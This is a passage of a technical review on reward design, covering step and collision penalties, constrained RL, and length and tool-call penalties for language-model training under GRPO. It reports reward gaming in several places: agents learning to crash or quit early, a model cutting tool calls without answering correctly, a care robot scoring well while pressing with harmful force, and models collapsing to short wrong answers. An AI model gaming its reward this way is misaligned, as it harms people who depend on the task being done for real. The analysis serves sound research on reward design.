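For L = 1, a crash on step 2 and a limit of 200 steps, this is about 0.005. The critical penalty for an agent that can reach a goal worth 1 on step 30 was about 0.071. Between these values, reaching the goal earns more than crashing, but crashing earns more than doing nothing, so an agent that can't yet find the goal would learn to crash.

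Some designers keep the penalty for collisions low, because an agent that drives badly may otherwise learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a penalty low enough to make crashes acceptable. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true size as the agent improves, so that the final policy is trained with the right reward.

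Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping rewards, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. Eight of these 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the two rewards separately and reporting the return for each. Four years later, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) found that reward design for driving had still received too little attention.

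Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a metric of how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. They warn that the metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

### What happens when experts use trial and error

Most designers choose reward values by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. This process can fit the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings instead of to the task.

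To measure this, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions in a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger and thirst task with 200-step episodes. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agent went without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 between the two rankings means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

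| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs, 107 rewards) | −0.08 to 0.25 |

So a reward that worked well in one setting was hardly more likely than any other to work well in the next. One of the most extreme cases was a reward close to a plain step penalty, which gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the agent spent roughly 90,000 training steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99. One possible reason is that a reward of −1 on every step adds up to −100 at 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8, so Q-values that start near 0 have much further to fall at the higher discount factor.

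Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to build the best agent they could for the same task. They could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward for not being hungry, but 97% of participants shaped the reward.

When food and water were in adjacent corners of the tiny grid, 83% of the experts' final rewards made the right policy the best one. Only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps, even though each number looks sensible alone.

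The participants' comments explain how this happened. 83% of participants judged how good each condition was and gave it a matching number, while only 30% talked about how the rewards would add up over time. A designer who thinks of a step penalty as mild disapproval can easily make the same mistake, because a penalty of 0.01 looks small but adds up to 2 over 200 steps.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if one of the participant's earlier rewards did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Because a single better result is enough, the 68% may overstate the problem. Some cases are clear, though, such as that of a participant who discarded a reward that produced 138,092 steps without hunger and submitted one that produced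 1,031 with the same algorithm.

Language models can now do the trial and error of designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that write a reward as code, train an agent with it and revise the code. Of the 30 design choices it tested, only four clearly helped, and most of those were simple, such as summarising the feedback from training. Agents could still score highly while behaving badly. Nine learned policies for simulated humanoid robots reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

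### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

A designer may know what result is acceptable without knowing how many steps a success is worth. *Constrained reinforcement learning* allows the designer to state the acceptable result directly. In the maze, for example, the aim could be to minimise the average number of steps N while keeping the success rate p at 95% or higher. The agent then maximises

λp − N,

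where the *multiplier* λ is the reward for success, measured in steps. After each round of training, the program raises λ if the success rate is below 95% and lowers it if the rate is above. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states this rule in general form. Dividing the formula by λ gives p − N/λ, which is the usual return with G = 1 and a step penalty of 1/λ. The method therefore adjusts the step penalty automatically.

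The 95% requirement would break the tie in the maze between the policy that always leaves on step 150 and the one that leaves on step 50 in 60% of episodes, because only the first policy meets it.

An adjustable penalty is most useful when the agent's skill changes a lot during training. Suppose the time limit is 100 steps and the agent can end the episode on the first step with no terminal reward. An expert that always succeeds on step 50 does better by going to the goal if λ is above 49, which means a step penalty below 0.020. A beginner that succeeds in 5% of episodes, also on step 50, takes 97.5 steps on average. It does better by trying only if λ is above 1,930, which means a penalty below about 0.0005. A fixed penalty low enough for the beginner is therefore about 40 times lower than the expert's limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, a 2020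 paper, treats the multiplier like a thermostat control because the pressure on costs changes as the agent learns.

The multiplier λ can also make training unstable. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that a fixed penalty weight is hard to choose, but that multipliers tend to overshoot and oscillate. If the agent improves slowly, λ keeps growing. In an experiment in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this made the updates larger and larger until the agent's performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers kept training stable.

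*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022) uses a similar remedy: the weights on the main reward and all the limits always add up to 1. It also starts the multipliers at zero so that the agent concentrates on the main reward at first. Some researchers still prefer a penalty. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tried a multiplier in a grid world and rejected it because it oscillated, although that paper aimed to infer a limit from an expert's behaviour.

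The designer's choice of which quantity to limit also matters. With success as the main reward and a limit of 60 steps on the average episode, the best policy in the maze is still the 50-step route. But an agent that takes the trapdoor on its first step also meets the limit. While the agent averages more than 60 steps, the program keeps raising the step penalty, which can easily pass the critical penalty. A requirement on the success rate avoids this, because an agent that fails quickly violates it.

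A limit is therefore the better choice when the designer can say how reliable the agent must be and expects its skill to change a lot. If time has a known price, as with the delivery robot's electricity, a fixed penalty expresses the task more directly and leaves less to tune.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot has to cross a warehouse to a charging dock. The designer gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and −0.5 for falling off a ramp, and subtracts 0.01 per step. The robot can also press a button to give up, with no terminal reward. A skilled robot would reach the dock on step 80. The robot can fall as early as step 10 and give up as early as step 1. The task ends after 400 steps.

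The designer starts by listing every way an episode can end and calculating the return for each. The list should also include the return of a weak policy. In this example, the weak policy reaches the dock on step 200 in 10% of episodes and runs out of time in the rest, taking 380 steps on average.

| Outcome | First design | Revised design | Revised, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock on step 80 | +0.20 | +0.80 | +0.31 |
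| Dock on step 400 | −3.00 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Weak policy | −3.70 | −0.85 | −0.23 |
| Out of time | −4.00 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Give up on step 1 | −0.01 | −1.0025 | −1.00 |
| Fall on step 10 | −0.60 | −1.025 | −0.94 |

In the first design, the skilled robot does best by going to the dock, because the actual penalty of 0.01 is below the critical penalty for both falling (1.5/70, or about 0.021) and giving up (1/79, or about 0.013). But the weak policy returns −3.70, far less than giving up or falling would. For this policy, trying beats giving up only if the step penalty is below 0.1/379, or about 0.0003.

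Lowering the penalty that far would leave little incentive to hurry, so it is better to penalize the bad endings more heavily. In the revised design, falling and giving up both give −1. The designer also reduces the step penalty to G/H, or 1/400 = 0.0025, so that without discounting, no success scores below zero. Since L is also 1, this penalty also equals L/H, so even a robot that never finds the dock scores slightly higher by using all its time than by failing early.

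Souza and Velho used almost the same design for their virtual dog, which also loses 1 for leaving the training area. This loss and the small step penalty together remove any incentive to leave early.

The table should include the discount factor that the learner will use. At γ = 0.99, a very late success scores below zero again, but every success still scores above every failure. If the robot can go round in circles, the designer should also check that the rewards for one lap add up to a negative number. Finally, the designer can judge the trade-off in the revised numbers. Replacing one success in a hundred with a fall lowers the average return by 0.02, as much as eight extra steps per episode. A designer who would not accept that extra fall to save eight steps per episode needs a larger penalty for falling.

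During training, the program should record the terminal rewards, the step penalties and any shaping rewards separately, and count each kind of ending, because policies that behave differently can have nearly the same return. The weak policy in the table returns −0.85. A policy that reaches the dock on step 80 in one episode out of ten and falls on step 10 in the rest returns −0.84. But the step penalties average 0.95 per episode for the weak policy and 0.04 for the one that usually falls.

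The designer should then repeat the test with an actual weak policy, such as the untrained network or an early version of the agent, because the assumed success rate may be wrong. Training with a second algorithm or discount factor is also worthwhile, because Booth and colleagues' rankings had so little in common. If the weak policy still does better by failing, the designer can start with a smaller step penalty and raise it as the robot improves, as Knox and colleagues suggest for collisions.

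Vasan and colleagues' guide adds a check on whether the robot will find the dock often enough to learn. A policy that succeeds in 10% of episodes, with episodes averaging 380 steps, reaches the dock only about five times in 20,000 steps, half as often as they recommend. The designer could try a different time limit, but the limit is part of this task, so changing it also changes the largest safe penalty. If the limit were 200 steps instead of 400, the penalty could rise to 0.005.

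## Penalties on length and tool calls in language models (2025–2026)

A language model doesn't need a button for giving up, as the warehouse robot does, because it can stop working at any moment by writing an answer, right or wrong. Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *Reasoning models* write long workings before they answer, and *agents* built on language models also call tools, such as a search engine, over many turns. This takes time and costs money. Since 2025, many developers have therefore trained these models with the same kind of reward as in the maze, a single reward for a correct answer minus a penalty for every token, turn or tool call.

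### When longer thinking doesn't pay

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001. A model can answer a question in 1,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or in 3,000 tokens and be right 70% of the time. The extra 2,000 tokens add 0.1 to the expected reward but subtract 0.2 in penalties, so the model's expected return is higher when it thinks briefly (0.5) than when it thinks longer and is right more often (0.4). The critical penalty, at which the two options have equal expected returns, is 0.1/2,000, or 0.00005 per token, half the penalty in this example.

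The same penalty can be harmless on another question. If the extra thinking raised accuracy from 10% to 90%, the gain would far outweigh the 0.2 penalty. On a question the model almost never solves, thinking adds almost nothing, so the best policy is to guess immediately.

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) calls the equivalent problem with tools *tool collapse*. A model that answers questions about a video can reply directly, zoom in, recall earlier footage or wait for more. Suppose a tool call reduces the reward by at least C, a wrong answer reduces it by η, and a correct answer adds 1. The paper proves that calling a tool earns less reward on average than replying directly if the call raises the chance of a correct answer by less than C/(1 + η), which is the critical-penalty formula for a single call.

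### Scoring answers against one another

Many of these models learn through *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16. The training program gives each answer a reward and converts it into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures the rewards' spread around their mean. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

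Adding the same constant to every reward in the group shifts the mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. This is another reason a success can score below zero without harm. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. This scaling property causes a problem when every answer in a group is wrong and their rewards differ only by the length penalty. The table shows four wrong answers with a penalty of 0.0001 per token.

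| Length in tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +1.34 |
| 400 | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.45 |
| 600 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| 800 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −1.34 |

If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, the reward differences and the standard deviation (0.022 here) would both shrink by the same factor, so the advantages would not change. Training on this group therefore favors shorter failed attempts, however small the penalty is.

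If the 800-token answer were correct instead, the advantages would be −0.53, −0.58, −0.63 and +1.73, so length would hardly affect them. The penalty therefore has the most influence on the questions the model most often gets wrong. If a model solves a question 20% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in about 3% of groups. At a success rate of 5% this rises to 44%, and at 1% to 85%.

*APR* (2026) points out that the size of the penalty also drops out when every answer in a group is correct. It adds that this holds only while the spread of the length penalties is much larger than the small constant that GRPO usually includes in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

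### Ways to charge for length

Developers of the first widely used length penalties mostly tried to keep a short failure from outscoring a long success. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each answer with the shortest and longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest).

A correct answer receives λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives λ when λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so it gets no bonus for brevity. The program multiplies this term by a weight w and adds it to the reward for correctness.

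The four wrong answers above would receive 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5, before weighting by w. Kimi's training subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.17, +0.17, 0 and −0.33. So the two shorter failures still become more likely, even without a bonus. Unlike in GRPO, a small w makes this effect small. The team found that the penalty slowed early training, so they switch it on later.

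*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applies no length penalty to the first 16,384 tokens. Over the next 4,096, the penalty grows steadily from 0 to 1, and generation stops at 20,480 tokens. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so even a correct answer with the full penalty scores 0, above the −1 of a wrong answer with no penalty. DAPO also discards every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, which removes the problem in the table.

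A 32-billion-parameter model scored 38% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) before the developers added the penalty and 41% afterwards. The last change, discarding the uniform groups, raised the score from 42% to 50%. Each figure includes all the earlier changes, so the order may have affected the size of each gain. A larger penalty may lower performance. *DARTS* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up training, reports that simply increasing the length penalty lowered performance by 2–7% across its tests.

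Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to meet it. L1-Exact has the reward

(1 if correct) − 0.0003 × |target − length|.

A correct answer that misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens scores below a wrong answer that meets it. Since the targets ran from 100 to 4,000 tokens and the limit was about 4,000, a miss of that size was possible but rare. L1-Max multiplies instead:

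(1 if correct) × [0.0003 × (target − length) + 0.5], with the bracket kept between 0 and 1.

A correct answer then scores at least 0, the same as a failure, and it falls to 0 when it overshoots the target by about 1,667 tokens. L1-Exact scored about 1% below the same base model trained without length control, and L1-Max matched that model. On four sets of maths problems, L1-Max averaged 46.2% with 720 tokens, compared with 41.0% and 752 tokens for an ordinary short-answer model of similar size.

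Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, charge only correct answers:

(1 if correct) × [1 − α × σ(z)].

Here z is the answer's length minus the average length of correct answers to the same question, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a parameter below 1. A correct answer always scores more than 1 − α, so it scores higher than any incorrect answer.

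After only 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy. It used 30% fewer on MATH, a set of competition problems, where its accuracy fell by 1 point, and about half as many on GSM8K, a set of easy school problems, with similar accuracy.

| Design | Lowest score for a success | Highest score for a failure | What separates wrong answers in an all-wrong group |
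|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | 1 − 0.5w | 0 | Length, for the longer ones |
| DAPO | 0 | −1 | Nothing, since it discards the group |
| L1-Exact | Below 0 after a miss of 3,333 tokens | 0 | Distance from the target |
| L1-Max | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Arora and Zanette | Above 1 − α | 0 | Nothing |

Of these designs, only L1-Exact can reward a short failure more than a long success at ordinary settings. Kimi's formula can do so only with a weight above 2.

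Even so, a reward that ranks every success above every failure can favor the less accurate policy, for the same reason as in the maze. Suppose Arora and Zanette's reward is used with α = 0.4, and the average and standard deviation of answer length are fixed. A policy that is right 70% of the time, with answers one standard deviation longer than average, earns about 0.50. A policy that is right 60% of the time, with answers one standard deviation shorter than average, earns about 0.54. Their proof that the penalty does not reduce accuracy assumes a model that can learn to answer every question correctly, which removes this trade-off.

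### A collapse that lowered the reward

In the most direct test of these designs, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters under 11 different rewards, keeping everything else the same. The simplest charge was

(1 if correct) − 0.3 × length/8,192,

where 8,192 is the longest reasoning the model could write in training. Any success scores at least 0.7 and any failure at most 0. The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

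| Reward | Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 1,000 | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Charge on every answer | 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Charge on every answer | 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, first run | 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, second run | 1,200 | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive bonus for short correct answers | 1,200 | 88.4% | 2,134 |

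The penalty seemed worthwhile at step 400, when the model had lost 2 points of accuracy and was using 41% fewer tokens. By step 1,200, accuracy had fallen another 19 points.

Putting the figures into the formula gives an average return of 0.68 before training, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at step 1,200. The collapse therefore lowered the model's return on these problems, which suggests that the problem was the learner rather than the reward. On OlympiadBench, a harder set, the reward was also part of the problem. Accuracy there fell from 54.2% to 32.5% between steps 400 and 1,200, but the savings in tokens offset the loss and kept the return at 0.28. These are test problems, so the returns in training may have differed somewhat.

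Division by the standard deviation is a plausible cause. It gives a group whose answers differ only by a few tokens in length as much weight as one whose answers differ in correctness, so the pressure to shorten never fades and training no longer optimizes the average return. Lee and colleagues also blame the division, but they are wrong that advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group become more alike. No advantage can exceed about 3.9 in a group of 16, and in their own worked case of two answers it is always 1. None of the experiments with the 11 rewards tested directly whether the division is the cause, which would have required training without it.

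With a bonus for short correct answers, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, but a group in which every answer is correct still trains it towards brevity at full strength. This may be why one of the two runs collapsed.

Lee and colleagues also report that a penalty on wrong answers leads to collapse even at a thirtieth of the strength of the bonus for correct ones. Two problems weaken this evidence. As printed, the formula for those runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of what the paper's analysis assumes. The run with the weakest penalty also began to collapse at step 600, the same step as the run with no penalty on wrong answers.

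Their remedy gives the bonus only to correct answers and adjusts its weight during training. The weight starts at 0.02, and each adjustment raises it by 2% while accuracy holds or cuts it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by 2 points. The weight resembles the adjustable multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning. The model kept its overall accuracy with 62% fewer tokens, although its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale.

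### Long answers to easy questions

A length penalty can give a long correct answer a negative advantage even though its reward is positive. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), adding the penalty lowers a correct answer's advantage from +1 to −0.17.

*Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, works out when a length penalty discourages correct answers. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer in its group, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If half the correct answers are short and a share p of all answers are correct, the group mean is 0.75p. A long correct answer scores below this mean when p exceeds two thirds, and training then makes every long solution to that question less likely, however sound its reasoning.

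A length penalty can give a long correct answer a negative advantage when the model also has shorter solutions that work. Discouraging the long answer is the intended effect on that question. The harm probably comes from generalisation, because a model that learns to avoid long derivations on easy questions may also avoid them on hard ones that need them. The Metis reasoning model declined during training, and its developers traced this to negative advantages on valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. They now set any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, but they made this change after the reasoning model had finished training and didn't rerun it, so they haven't shown that the change would have prevented the decline.

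*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a related distortion. If only correct answers receive a length penalty, the wrong answers lower the group's average penalty. When 4 of 16 answers are correct, the program in effect compares each correct answer's length with a quarter of the average correct length. This weakens the advantage of correct answers most when they are rare.

How much a model can safely shorten its answers depends on how hard the questions are for it. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can cut the length of its GSM8K answers by 90% and still answer correctly, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its answers much less. Accuracy collapses when answers are shorter than the model needs. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied the strength of a penalty that rescales the reward. At a strength of 1.0,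 the answers became much shorter but the model improved little on its starting point. At 0.33, the model kept most of the gain in accuracy and its answers were still considerably shorter.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses a reward that favours longer reasoning on questions where the longer answers in the group are more often right, favours shorter reasoning where short answers are enough, and has no length preference otherwise.

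The effect of a length penalty also depends on the model's stage of training, as it did for agents that gave up before they had learned the task. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tested this on a small task, multiplying a row of numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct product minus a penalty for length. A model that had trained for a long time on written examples became accurate and quick under this penalty. Applying the same penalty to an earlier version made training fail. The later version could already reach correct answers by a shorter route, so the penalty only had to make it do so more often.

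### Multiplying instead of subtracting: tool calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, set out to reduce unnecessary searches and code runs. Their method, OTC, multiplies the reward for correctness by a factor that falls with the number of calls m. One version uses

cos(πm/(2m + c)),

where c is the maximum number of calls. With a limit of 4, a correct answer earns 1 without any calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer earns 0 however few calls it makes, so a quick failure can never outscore a slow success. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two terms. They found that the model then raised its reward by calling fewer tools without answering correctly.

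The version above trains with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group of sampled answers. The version for GRPO, used for the maths results in the table, compares m with the fewest calls in any correct answer found so far.

| Model and test | Accuracy without OTC → with | Calls without OTC → with |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, general knowledge (NQ) | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 |
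| 7B, multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 3B, general knowledge (NQ) | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 |
| 3B, multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| 7B, maths (AIME 2024) | 36.7% → 36.7% | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| 1.5B, maths (AIME 2024) | 23.3% → 20.0% | 2.2 → 1.1 |

The larger model, with 7 billion parameters (7B), made about a third as many tool calls with almost no loss of accuracy, while the smaller ones lost up to 5 points. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 3B model trained with GRPO gained 4 points on NQ with fewer calls.

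*AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the question, criticises OTC for a 14.2% drop in accuracy. This figure is the drop in the last row of the table, expressed in relative terms, and it amounts to one question on a 30-question exam. AdaTIR's own gain of 6.6 points on the same exam, with 44.4% fewer calls, amounts to two questions.

Multiplication protects a correct answer, but on its own it gives an agent no reason to keep searching when every attempt fails. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, deal with this by paying for evidence. Their reward is

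value × efficiency.

The reward is a value multiplied by an efficiency factor. The value is 1 for a success and, for a failure, b times the share of the necessary evidence that the agent found. The efficiency factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how the number of tool calls compares with the task's budget, which Ye and colleagues fix before training. A failure scores at most 1.5b and a success at least 0.5, so b must stay below a third for every success to outscore every failure. An agent that gives up without searching earns 0, the lowest possible reward, so training on a group of failed attempts no longer reinforces quitting at once.

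They also add a recorded success to every group. Once the agent makes no tool calls in any of its attempts, the penalty is the same for all of them, and nothing in the group favours using tools. The recorded success raises the group's mean reward, so failed attempts without calls get a negative advantage.

Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes, each with a low-effort and a high-effort setting that the user chooses in the prompt. On GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need several tools, five of the six combinations of size and setting succeeded more often than the untrained model, with fewer tool calls. The sixth matched the untrained model's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, the 4B and 27B models kept or raised their success rates, but the 9B model lost accuracy at both settings. Partway through training, a 27B comparison model with a conventional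 efficiency reward drifted towards making no calls.

Models can stop using tools even without a penalty on tool calls. *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to examine videos with tools, reports that the average number of calls fell from 2.5 to 0 within seven steps of ordinary GRPO. Adding a penalty for *skipping* the tools kept the model using them. When an agent trained with a penalty on calls abandons its tools, a training run without that penalty can therefore help show whether the penalty is responsible. If it is, its timing may matter, since *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports that strong tool penalties early in training can stop a model from learning when tools help.

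### Agents that stop too soon

In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model drew an image, checked it and then either corrected it or declared it finished, with a penalty of 0.5 for declaring a wrong image finished. The experimenters compared this reward with one that added a bonus for correctly declaring an image finished and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already right. Under the first reward, stopping was worthwhile only if the model was certain the image was correct, whereas under the second it was worthwhile at 50% confidence.

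The second model stopped too early. In 112 of its 116 final failures, it had declared a wrong image finished. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% under the first reward. Each reward had only one run, from the same seed, so the 3-point gap could partly be chance, though the pattern of failures is harder to explain by chance.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that decides when another model should stop reasoning. A penalty for exceeding the budget alone would encourage the controller to stop the model before it had solved the question. The reward therefore also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused, which works like the larger penalty for giving up in the warehouse example.

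Quitting early is sometimes the right decision, and a developer can allow it without making it part of the reward. *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents during a task to predict whether they can still finish within budget, and stops those that predict they can't. Because this rule is applied when running the agent rather than through the reward, it can't train the agent to fail. It saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

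Penalties can also help an agent explore. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained two agents with 1.5 billion parameters on the same games with the same random seed, one with a penalty and one without. The penalised agent repeated fewer observations, returned to fewer places and succeeded more often. It also made about half as many repeated attempts at actions with unmet preconditions. The result resembles the benefit Koenig and Simmons found in small mazes, but it comes from a single run of each agent.

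### Progress rewards over many turns

An agent that works for 30 turns and then fails learns little from a reward of 0. Potential-based shaping can reward its progress without changing which policy is optimal. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies this method to language-model agents, with a potential that can depend on the whole conversation so far.

However, this kind of shaping can have no effect when combined with GRPO. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests, and each passing test adds 0.05 to the potential. One attempt gets 9 tests to pass but fails to complete the repair. It receives +0.25 for the five extra tests and −0.45 when the potential drops to 0 at the end, a total of −0.2. An attempt that gives up immediately also receives −0.2. Without discounting, every attempt at the same task receives this total, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the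 group mean.

Shaping can help only if the program scores each turn separately. *UserRL* (2025) compares several ways to do this, including *reward-to-go*, which gives each turn the sum of the rewards from that turn onward. With the potential above and no discounting, that sum is the final reward minus the potential at the start of the turn. For the same outcome, a turn therefore scores higher if it starts with fewer tests passing. In a successful attempt, a turn that starts with 4 tests passing scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and one that starts with 9 passing scores 0.55. In a failed attempt, the same turns score −0.2 and −0.45.

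*HarnessMDP* (2026) applies Ng and colleagues' theorem to a *harness*, the software around a language model that controls what the model does next. But its experiments set every potential to 0 and reward only the final result, so they provide no evidence that shaping speeds up learning.

Many developers instead use partial credit, which an agent keeps even if it fails. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards an agent for each required step it completes. Because extra calls raise the chance of matching a required step, it also penalizes calls beyond one and a half times the number the task needs, so a task that needs four calls allows six without penalty. Unlike a potential, partial credit distinguishes between attempts in a group where every attempt fails, and the one that got furthest can score highest. But partial credit changes the task, so the developer has to check that no unfinished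 attempt can earn more than a finished one, as Ye and colleagues did with their limit on b.
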